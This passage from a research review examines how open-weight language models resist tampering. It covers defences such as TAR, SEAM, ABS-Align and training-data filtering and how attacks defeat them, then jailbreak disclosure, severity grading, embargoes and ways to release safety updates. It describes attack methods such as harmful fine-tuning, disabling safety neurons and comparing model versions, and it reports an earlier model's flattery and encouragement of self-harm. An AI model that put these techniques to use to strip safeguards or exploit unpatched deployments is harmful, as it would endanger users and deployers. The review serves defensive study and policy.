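Both defences assume that an attacker has to fine-tune the model. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested them with simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*). Success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The table shows the share of harmful requests that an eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model answered, first with no attack and then under the most successful attack.

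| Set of requests | Ordinary safety training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 86% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 28% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 99% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 98% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 38% |

SEAM did barely better than ordinary safety training. TAR did much better, and the 16% at the bottom of the range comes from TAR on a smaller Llama model. But the TAR model already answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before anyone attacked it. The study also gives two figures, 33% and 77%, for what seems to be the same attack on TAR with the same requests, so the HarmBench result for TAR is hard to trust.

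The success rates also favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the main attack worked. When they chose a single variant in advance, based on other requests, it succeeded against SEAM 58% of the time on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench, where five variants were enough to reach 90%.

TAR lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68% to 47%, while SEAM lowered it only to 63%. Kuo and colleagues also built a defence against their own main attack and added it to TAR. In their test, the combination still gave harmful answers 67% of the time under that attack and 43% of the time after harmful fine-tuning.

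### What happens when the attacker keeps going

There are many defences against harmful fine-tuning besides TAR and SEAM. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defences and concluded that they share a weakness. Each protects the model against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated fine-tuning run, but the developer can't hold attackers to those limits once the weights are public. The developer has to choose a defence before release, and the attacker then sees the result before deciding how long to train.

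They tested six of the 15, but not TAR or SEAM, on four models with seven or eight billion weights. The attack was ordinary fine-tuning for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. A grading model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to someone with a harmful request.

All 72 attacks on defended models left the model more harmful than at release, by 0.37 on average. In the most intensive attacks on Llama 3.1, the defences made almost no difference, with the six defended models finishing between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

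Attackers didn't always get a useful model, though. The VAA defence kept a Zephyr model's harmfulness score below 0.07 throughout, but that model was already much weaker than the original before the attack, scoring 0.43 on general abilities against 0.66. With VAA on a Qwen model, harmfulness rose, but general ability fell from 0.46 to 0.26. Another defence, designed to cause such a collapse in ability, did less well on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 and ability fell only from 0.57 to 0.50.

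Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with one set of harmful examples, and measured general ability with only 600 questions. Those limits matter more for the ranking of the defences than for the overall result, since harmfulness rose in every run.

Unlearning has fared no better at making harmful knowledge hard to recover. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning techniques have tended to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

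### Spreading safety through the network

If a model's safety depends on a small number of neurons, an attacker can disable only those. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes ABS-Align, a method meant to make safety depend on more of the network. The developer finds the neurons that matter most for safety and switches them off in stages, starting with the most important, while training the model to refuse without them. The developer then switches them all back on, so the model has both its old safeguards and the new ones.

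Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tried this on four Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with two to eight billion weights. They then attacked the models by running a new search for safety neurons and disabling them. The scores again run from 0 to 1, and more useful harmful answers score higher.

| Model | Disabling neurons: before → after ABS-Align | Suppressing the refusal direction: before → after |
|---|---|---|
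| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion) | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

These are large improvements, and the models hardly became more likely to refuse harmless requests. Disabling the targeted neurons seems to have made the difference. When the researchers gave the Gemma model the same training without disabling any neurons, its score fell only to 0.52, and when they disabled random neurons, it fell only to 0.50.

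ABS-Align also helped against jailbreaks that weren't used in its training. Across ten kinds of these, the average success rate fell from 42% to 13% for Gemma and from 69% to 27% for Qwen. If most products ran models this resistant, people attacking those products would have more to learn from the next safety fix.

The results are less reassuring about private attackers than the table suggests. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko excluded harmful fine-tuning from their tests, so a cheap and common way of removing refusals may still work. They did consider an attacker who knows about the defence, but that attacker did nothing more than disable up to three times as many neurons, which raised the scores to between 0.25 and 0.39. A different published attack on safety neurons already reached 0.44 against the protected Qwen model.

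### Teaching safety during pretraining

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned nearly everything else. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) added them during pretraining, the first stage of training. They split the training documents into passages of about 100 words and inserted a short verdict after each one, stating whether the passage was safe and, if not, what kind of harm it contained. The text stopped after an unsafe verdict. The model learned to produce such verdicts about its own writing and to stop after an unsafe one.

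After harmful fine-tuning, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained this way on 100 billion tokens complied with 7% of harmful requests, while two comparison models complied with more than 75%. The method worked less well when the verdicts were added only after pretraining, because harmful fine-tuning quickly erased the learned behavior.

But the 7% figure depends on the model's provider controlling the fine-tuning and the software that runs the model. That control lets the provider mix safety examples into the attacker's data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a verdict. The provider can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights. When Li and colleagues removed both measures, compliance after harmful fine-tuning rose to 79.5%. Even harmless fine-tuning raised it from zero to about 21%. They say that the method fails in the open-weight setting.

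### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

All of these defences protect a model that may still contain dangerous knowledge. Filtering the training text is meant to keep that knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker has none to recover.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and, for some of them, filtered out text about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Their strictest filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

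O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The models still resisted substantially, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the other safeguards.

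The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so a determined person could afford the computing. Collecting suitable text might be a bigger obstacle, but Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how big. The tests also used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and some are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer got 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so the researchers also used harder sets.

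Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the passage can also read it, which limits how much the model adds. A second safeguard blocked the model from helping in this way, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model.

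How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can keep out whole fields of science, but not simple tendencies such as offensive language, and perhaps not narrow topics. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, so OpenAI's filtering may have kept out less than the company intended. They leave open whether filtering can work when harmful and useful skills overlap as much as they do in computer security, which would be the problem with a filtered successor to GLM-5.3.

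A model can also work out facts that the filter removed. Li and colleagues showed this with a small model trained on invented facts about drugs and their effects. They removed every statement that answered a question like "what causes heart failure?" but kept statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure", since patients need to know about side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43% of the harmful questions. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 73% to 54%.

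### Does ignorance make a model slow to learn?

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argued in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing knowledge from a model is not enough to make it resist fine-tuning, because what a model knows and how fast it can learn are separate properties.

Two models can be equally unable to do a task even though only one is tamper-resistant. For example, a tiny model with two weights, *a* and *b*, outputs *a* × *b* × *x*, and an attacker wants it to output *x*, which is either 1 or −1. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the output is always 0, but one training step of the right size changes *a* to 1 and makes the model perfect. If both weights are 0, the output is also always 0, but changing either weight alone has no effect, so standard training finds no direction that helps and the model never learns the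 task.

Rosati and colleagues then tested the real models from O'Brien and colleagues. They changed the filtered model's weights in a way that took little computation and left its answers the same, but altered how it responded to training. After 293 training steps on the biology questions, the altered model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, compared with 58.5% for the unchanged filtered model and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the unchanged filtered model.

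Rosati and colleagues call the original evidence of tamper resistance an artifact of how the weights were written down. Their experiment doesn't fully support that claim. They ran a short attack three times, while the original study ran attacks of up to 10,000 steps. On questions kept out of the training, the altered filtered model still scored below the unfiltered one, 54% to 60%. The result does show that counting attack steps against one form of a model can overstate its resistance, and they say filtering may still be useful.

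Whichever side is right, releasing a filtered model doesn't make an earlier unfiltered one any safer. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones so that others could study the difference, and anyone who wants the biology knowledge that filtering removed can download it. Filtering helps a developer most when it is done for a model's first release. If it starts with a later release, it helps only as the older model becomes too weak to be worth using.

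### Attackers who also have the earlier version

None of these studies tested a defence against an attacker who used the earlier version of the model to help defeat it. Kuo, Zloczower, Dashtbani and their colleagues all had the original models, but used them only to measure how much the defences helped. Rosati and colleagues compared the filtered and unfiltered models without using one to attack the other. In their main tests, Li and colleagues assumed the attacker couldn't download any weights.

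Casper and colleagues list several kinds of tampering that nobody had tried against tamper-resistant training as of March 2026. Two of these, merging models and training one model on another's answers, involve a second model, though it needn't be an earlier version of the same model.

The omission is odd, because a developer could apply TAR, SEAM or ABS-Align to a model that is already public, as the researchers did. An attacker could then have both the original and the protected version. Comparing two versions has already helped researchers restore part of what a Zephyr model lost through unlearning, so it might weaken these defences too.

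For now, a private attacker would often do better using the original model than the protected version. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, the original Llama 3.1 answered 86% of the BeaverTails requests under attack and scored 68% on general knowledge. The TAR version answered 28% and scored 47%. None of these studies produced a protected model that was both more capable than the original and able to resist attack on its own.

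## How jailbreaks and their fixes are disclosed

Someone who finds a new jailbreak for an open-weight model has to decide whom to tell, and the developer has to decide how much to explain when it publishes a fix. Both decisions affect deployers who still run the old version. The usual practice for flaws in ordinary software is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it only after the maker has had time to fix it.

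### How it works for software

The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker. Everyone who knows about the flaw then keeps it secret for a limited period, called an embargo, while the maker prepares a patch. The maker releases the patch, and the maker or the finder publishes a description of the flaw so that users know why they should install the patch.

People reporting a flaw turn to a coordinator when they are inexperienced or short of time, when they disagree with the maker, or when the flaw affects several makers' products. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988. CERT/CC can tell all the makers, arrange for them to publish together, and issue its own advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding.

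Each step depends on an assumption. A private report is useful only if somebody reads it and can fix the flaw. An embargo works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime and nobody leaks it. A patch works only if the maker can repair the flaw without rebuilding the product.

The biggest assumption behind publication is that the fix can reach users. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that knowledge of a flaw can help attackers if deployers have no way to protect themselves. Companies that host their own software can often patch most customers quickly. Makers of installed software have to wait for users to act, and some internet-connected devices have to be physically replaced. An open-weight model is like installed software if its deployer watches for new versions, and more like a device that needs replacing if the deployer has forgotten about it.

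CERT/CC has already handled a flaw that no one was clearly responsible for fixing. It warned that attackers can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's weights. The researchers who invented gradient descent couldn't repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

People who find jailbreaks in AI models have far fewer places to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026). Both have a stake in it, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But much of their evidence comes from the companies' published rules.

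They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

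Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for submissions.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

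Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements that keep dangerous answers and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. The agreements would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose year-round reporting channels and, eventually, an independent organisation, modelled on CERT/CC, to receive jailbreaks, grade them and notify every affected company at once.

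Their essay doesn't cover Chinese developers such as Zhipu AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), accepted for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, is a broader survey of 264 companies that sell AI products, including DeepSeek and Huawei. Of these, 36% offered no public way to report a flaw of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws in their policies.

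The table shows how many policies accepted or excluded some of the AI flaws they mentioned. Model extraction means stealing a model or copying how it works. Prompt injection means slipping an AI system instructions that its operator didn't intend.

| Kind of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
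| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies were much more willing to receive reports of ways to steal their models than of ways to misuse them. The numbers are small, and a company that doesn't mention jailbreaks might still accept a report of one. The study's data also end in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its programme for Fable 5.

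### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

Many developers don't regard a jailbreak as a bug they can fix. OpenAI's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, describes model safety problems as unsuited to a bounty programme because they aren't separate flaws the company can fix directly. Meta objected that such problems can't be reproduced consistently. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible.

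Google has also said that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google doesn't think a bounty programme is the right format for problems with a model's content. It asks users to report these problems through buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and could flag a bad answer, but they could not explain the method that produced it and received no acknowledgement.

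They also dispute that fixes take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both positions can be right if Google means fixing the underlying weakness and they mean blocking known ways of exploiting it. A company can block those quickly on its own servers. An open-weight developer can publish a filter just as quickly, but deployers have to install it, so Google's pessimism is more justified for open-weight models than for Google's own hosted models.

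The argument about a user's own session is weaker, because a jailbreak can harm other people. A private attacker can use one to plan a crime, and a jailbreak of a bank's assistant might give access to another customer's money. Google accepts reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data, and pays up to $20,000 for them. A researcher who used a jailbreak to move money could therefore report the change to the account, even though the jailbreak alone wouldn't qualify.

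Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also ignore jailbreak reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. This is plausible, but they give no example of a company ignoring a report for that reason.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Developers usually grade the jailbreaks they receive, often by unpublished rules, and they have an interest in giving low grades. A dispute in June 2026 showed the problem with having no shared scale. Researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and that Anthropic withdrew it from the public. Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially narrow, while the government stressed how credible its source was.

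When Anthropic restored access, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
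- how many different tasks and targets it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would be CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects it.

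This rule could give many jailbreaks of an open-weight model a score of zero, because anyone can download a copy with its refusals already removed. That score would be fair for an attacker using the model privately, but it would not reflect the danger to a bank whose assistant has access to customers' accounts.

Under this scale, a published fix could also make an old jailbreak more serious. The score for how easily attackers could obtain a jailbreak ranges from zero, if a trusted researcher keeps it secret, to the full score if it is already public. If a fix revealed the jailbreak, this score would rise for every product still on the old version. Graders can also raise the final level when no fix is likely soon, which would be appropriate for a model whose copies nobody updates.

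CNAS, a think tank in Washington, wants the US government to receive and grade jailbreaks itself, test them on many companies' models and decide when to make them public. Its suggested responses include checking users' identities and shutting off public access, but a developer can't do either for weights that people have already downloaded. It also suggests strengthening the systems that attackers are likely to target, which would work no matter what model an attacker used.

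### When the fix is public from the start

A company with a hosted model can fix it without revealing the fix. Anthropic, for example, can make Fable 5's filters stricter, and users will notice only that the model declines some requests it used to answer. The company can then wait six months to describe the jailbreak, or never describe it.

An open-weight developer can't repair deployed models without publishing the fix, because deployers get it by downloading it, and attackers can download it too. If comparing the old and new weights reveals the weakness, releasing the fix ends any embargo on the details before any deployer has installed it. The same is true of most software patches, but software makers often deliver patches automatically, and some know who their customers are.

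CERT/CC advises makers to notify the companies that build on their products, and says this works better when the maker knows who most of them are. A developer whose model anyone can download anonymously will know only some of its deployers. It might know about the cloud companies that offer the model and a few large customers, but not about a student who uses it in a homework app.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak in a product may not know which model the product uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model forward relevant reports to its developer or tell researchers which model they use. Naming the model would also help attackers, who could then practise on their own copy, so forwarding reports seems better for a bank.

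### Whom to tell first

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a researcher who finds one may need to report it to many organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. To shorten this, they built FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026 that turns one set of answers into a standard report for many recipients.

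Before building their own reporting system, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing ones and consulted 49 experts. The existing systems' forms had between seven and 53 questions and often classified flaws in incompatible ways. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight coordinated to some extent with other organisations, but recipients didn't pass reports on by default, so the person who found a flaw still had to warn everyone.

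FLARE-AI requires the reporter to answer six questions and suggests who should receive the report, but the reporter makes the final choice. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, which can coordinate disclosure among the affected companies and give the flaw a public reference number, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

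Sending a report to everyone at once is convenient, but CERT/CC says that leaks become more likely as more people learn of a flaw and as the embargo gets longer. It suggests shorter embargoes for cases that involve many companies. A company that publishes its fix before the others can also put them at risk. For example, if one jailbreak worked on GLM-5.3 and three hosted models, and Zhipu AI published its fix first, attackers could study the fix and try what they learned on the other three.

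It would be safer if the companies that can fix their models privately did so first. Hosted-model companies and cloud services that run GLM-5.3 for other businesses could add a filter within days. Zhipu AI would need to be told about the jailbreak just as early, because retraining takes longest, but it would publish its fix last. This order works only if Zhipu AI is willing to wait for its competitors and they tell it when they have finished.

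Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged among its members. They name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as members, but no Chinese developer.

Some copies of an open-weight model will never get a fix, even with careful planning. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, partly accounts for this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, published in August 2026. It normally tells the affected developer about a security flaw first and publishes the flaw within 60 days, unless the two agree to wait longer. It may also warn other developers and the platforms that host the model. But it may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when the flaw is in an open-weight model and nobody can feasibly patch it.

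That exception is sensible for instructions that would help someone make a weapon. But if researchers applied it to every jailbreak of an open-weight model, deployers would stay uninformed indefinitely, because an old copy will nearly always exist somewhere. A bank that can't update its model for months could still add a filter or stop the assistant from making payments, but only if someone told it about the jailbreak.

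### Do embargoes still make sense?

AI models can now find some software flaws from a vague hint, and maintainers have begun to ask whether keeping a flaw secret achieves anything. Jeremy Stanley, who helps handle security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, started a debate about this on 28 April with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), posted to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. He was receiving a flood of reports from people using language models, and was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find a flaw that a model had found, and to stop embargoing such flaws.

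Willy Tarreau, another maintainer, had largely done so already. Tarreau (2026) replied that embargoes now harm security because they leave users exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem. He releases fixes immediately and leaves unnecessary details out of the public notes. He also doubted that secrecy helps when only the best models find a flaw, since a determined person could find it more slowly by running a small model several times. Allard (2026) went further and said embargoes had been a poor idea from the beginning.

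Dahlman (2026) defended embargoes. He distinguished between a flaw that someone finds with a small model on a home computer and one that Anthropic spends tens of thousands of dollars on computing to find. He also argued that AI has reduced the cost of finding flaws much faster than the difficulty of fixing them, and that dropping embargoes would interrupt maintainers more often without getting fixes out sooner.

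Stanley's practical difficulties mattered at least as much as the theory. His projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but the number of reports was causing accidental leaks, and developers were using public AI services to write fixes that were supposed to be secret. Making reports public immediately would let more people help. Some colleagues told him that other people couldn't find the same flaws so easily, because AI services are slow and expensive. Stanley kept embargoes but decided to continue reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary ones.

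Better evidence came from people comparing reports. Bachmeyer (2026) quotes Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, saying that several people were independently reporting the same flaws. In May, Coopersmith (2026) pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of major internet name servers who seemed to agree with Stanley. But ROI AI (2026), which had reported about a dozen problems to OpenStack, said nobody had called any of them a duplicate. It objected to OpenStack publishing one of these reports and said it wouldn't have reported the flaw if it had known OpenStack would publish it.

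This last complaint is a reason not to abolish embargoes, because maintainers depend on people choosing to report flaws to them. CERT/CC takes a middle position, advising makers to reconsider an embargo, and perhaps fix and publish sooner, when a second person independently finds the same flaw.

Dahlman's distinction is useful for jailbreaks. If a few simple attempts get past a model's refusals, an embargo on one more jailbreak protects almost nobody. A rare universal jailbreak for a well-defended model is worth keeping secret for a while. How rare such jailbreaks are can change quickly. CNAS reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, a result published in January 2026. In April, the UK's AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

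Both of those are closed systems, so an embargo can end once the company has repaired its servers. The copies of an open-weight model will never all be safe, so an embargo can at most give willing deployers time to act. Its length should depend on how quickly they can act and how soon someone else is likely to find the jailbreak.

### The case for publishing mitigations in full

A developer could instead publish everything it used to fix the model, including the training examples, any filter and the tests it ran. Anthropic notes that security researchers have long believed that publishing software flaws responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. This argument applies to models only if defenders can use what the developer publishes.

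If a developer publishes the training examples, filter and tests from a safety fix, a deployer with its own fine-tuned variant of the model could add the examples to its training or install the filter in front of the old model. It could also run the tests to find out whether its variant has the weakness. Other developers could repair the same problem in their models, and outside researchers could check that the fix works. Attackers who run their own copy of the model would gain little, because they can already remove its refusals.

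The main drawback of full publication is that people attacking products would get a list of requests to try on anyone who hadn't updated. A full description can also help people defeat the fix itself, as with the safety-restoring tool that failed against an attacker who had a copy of it. Full publication still seems clearly worthwhile for a model that is easy to jailbreak anyway, but it is harder to justify for a rare jailbreak that works on assistants with access to people's money.

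For those cases, the developer could announce the fix and its urgency immediately, share the examples privately with known deployers and other developers, and publish them later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal also separates a general account from the full prompts. But they would allow the general account to be published once a fix exists, which may be too early for an open-weight model whose deployers take months to install fixes. The waiting period would have to start when deployers can first download the fix and last long enough for a reasonably careful deployer to test and install it.

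### What written policies cover

Companies' published policies mostly address other parts of the process. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) explains how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software. OpenAI tells the maker privately, usually publishes only with the maker's consent and doesn't commit to a timetable. The policy doesn't apply to OpenAI's own models, so it doesn't cover how the company would announce a safety fix for gpt-oss.

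Piao and colleagues sorted the contents of 168 reporting policies and security contact pages into 15 kinds of provision, such as rewards, legal protection and response times. None of the 15 concerns how a company should publish a fix for its own model. Transluce's policy is more relevant because it covers open-weight flaws that nobody can patch, but it governs what an outside evaluator reveals. A developer following it would still have to decide whether to warn deployers before releasing new weights, and how much to tell them.

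## Ways to release a safety update

When a safety fix is ready, the developer has to decide what to publish, who gets the fix first and what to do about the old version. The developer can combine most of the options below.

An invented example makes the ways to release an update easier to compare. A developer has published version 1 of an open-weight model, and a bank uses it for a customer-service assistant that can make payments. Testers find that version 1 often fails to refuse harmful requests written as a scene from a play, so the developer trains version 2 to refuse them. The bank needs eight weeks to test version 2 before switching. A thief is trying to get the bank's assistant to send out other people's money. A fraudster with no interest in the bank got past version 1's refusals long ago and runs it on a home computer to write scam emails.

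### Publishing the new version beside the old one

The simplest choice is to publish version 2 and leave version 1 available. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases to show how little control this gives a developer. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

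Each deployer of an open-weight model decides whether to update it. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, make this point in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They add that when many products rely on a few open models, one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all of them.

Suppose a bank takes eight weeks to replace version 1 of an open-weight model with version 2, which contains a safety fix. During those weeks, an attacker can download both versions, look for requests that only version 1 answers, and try them on the bank's system. This attack stops working once the bank has updated. Nobody has measured how much comparing the versions would help an attacker, and it would help very little if version 1 is easy to jailbreak anyway. The update doesn't stop a fraudster who runs their own copy of the model, because they can keep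 using version 1.

If the old version stays available, honest users lose nothing. If version 2 starts misunderstanding customers, the bank can go back to version 1. Researchers can check whether the fix worked and study how safety changes over time, as in the tests on four generations of Gemma. DeepSeek's original R1, for example, stayed available after Microsoft published a safer version.

### Withdrawing the old version

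The developer could also remove version 1 from its official pages. Casper and colleagues accept that this can make a model much less accessible, but nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have. They list pulling and replacing a hazardous model as a possible strategy, but leave it outside the scope of their paper.

Modified copies make it even harder to withdraw a model thoroughly. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them variants of other models. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights which model a variant came from, but Casper and colleagues estimate that doing this for a whole site would take millions of comparisons.

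Withdrawing version 1 doesn't protect the bank, because the bank still runs it and the fraudster has a copy. The thief may already have a copy too, or can look for one elsewhere. Withdrawal mostly stops casual users who haven't downloaded version 1 yet and won't search for long.

Removing the old version can harm people with good reasons to want it. A researcher may be unable to repeat an experiment. If the bank loses its copy and needs version 1 back, it might have to trust a stranger's upload. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes through many hands, someone is more likely to add harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors.

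In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a broader case against restricting access. Gomes argues that restrictions push people who have no supervised alternative towards informal channels and unmonitored providers, and that they would make countries without the computing power to train their own models more dependent on foreign companies.

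His evidence is mostly about other restrictions. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of export-controlled AI chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. These examples show that people get round restrictions, but not that the restrictions did more harm than good. His argument is stronger against keeping powerful models from whole countries than against withdrawing version 1, since users can freely get version 2 instead.

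Gomes would rather build safeguards into the chips that run the models, so that people could share weights widely while the hardware checked how they were used. Such a system would have to deal with the many older chips still in use, probably including the fraudster's.

### Licences and laws

A developer can use the model's licence to ask deployers to move to the new version. When Google released its first Gemma models, it told users in the terms to "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version" (Willison, 2024). Willison found similar wording in other licences and disliked it, because one of the main benefits of running your own model is that nobody can change it and break instructions you have carefully tested.

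A clause like this might make the bank move faster, since the bank has lawyers and a reputation to protect, though eight weeks of testing could well count as reasonable effort. The fraudster would ignore it. Not every developer wants such control. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, that model's licence is close to the very permissive MIT licence, except for one clause with a $10 billion threshold.

Licence terms also tend to get lost as models spread. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* require anyone who passes on a model, or a variant of it, to hold the next user to the same restrictions. But Concordia AI and Zhipu AI report that such restrictions don't reliably carry over when people upload modified versions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

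Government rules on the most serious kinds of misuse have so far mostly required companies to be transparent about their risks rather than to adopt particular technical measures, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both work this way. The EU's voluntary code of practice also asks developers of the riskiest models to test them and report serious incidents. In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to tell users what risks and responsibilities come with a downloaded model. A warning on version 1's page would fit that aim.

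The EU also places some of a developer's legal duties on anyone who significantly modifies a general-purpose model. Gomes sees a blind spot in this rule, because removing a model's refusals takes too little computing to count as significant. Concordia AI and Zhipu AI describe a looser test that also asks whether the change affects systemic risk, so a regulator might have more room to act than Gomes suggests. Under either test, the bank could probably install a small safety fix without taking on the developer's duties. Gomes adds that the EU's revised product liability rules make deployers liable for the modified models they use. That gives a bank that has fine-tuned its own variant a reason not to ignore a published fix.

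### Never publishing the version without safety training

A developer can publish the safety-trained chat model without the base model. The best evidence for this approach is Zhou and colleagues' attack, which needed both models and relied mostly on the base model.

This has to be the developer's policy from the start, because a base model it has already published is as hard to recall as version 1. Even then, it gives little protection, because an attacker can usually strip the chat model's refusals without the base model, or download a copy that someone else has stripped. If the developer publishes enough variants of the same original, an attacker may even be able to reconstruct it.

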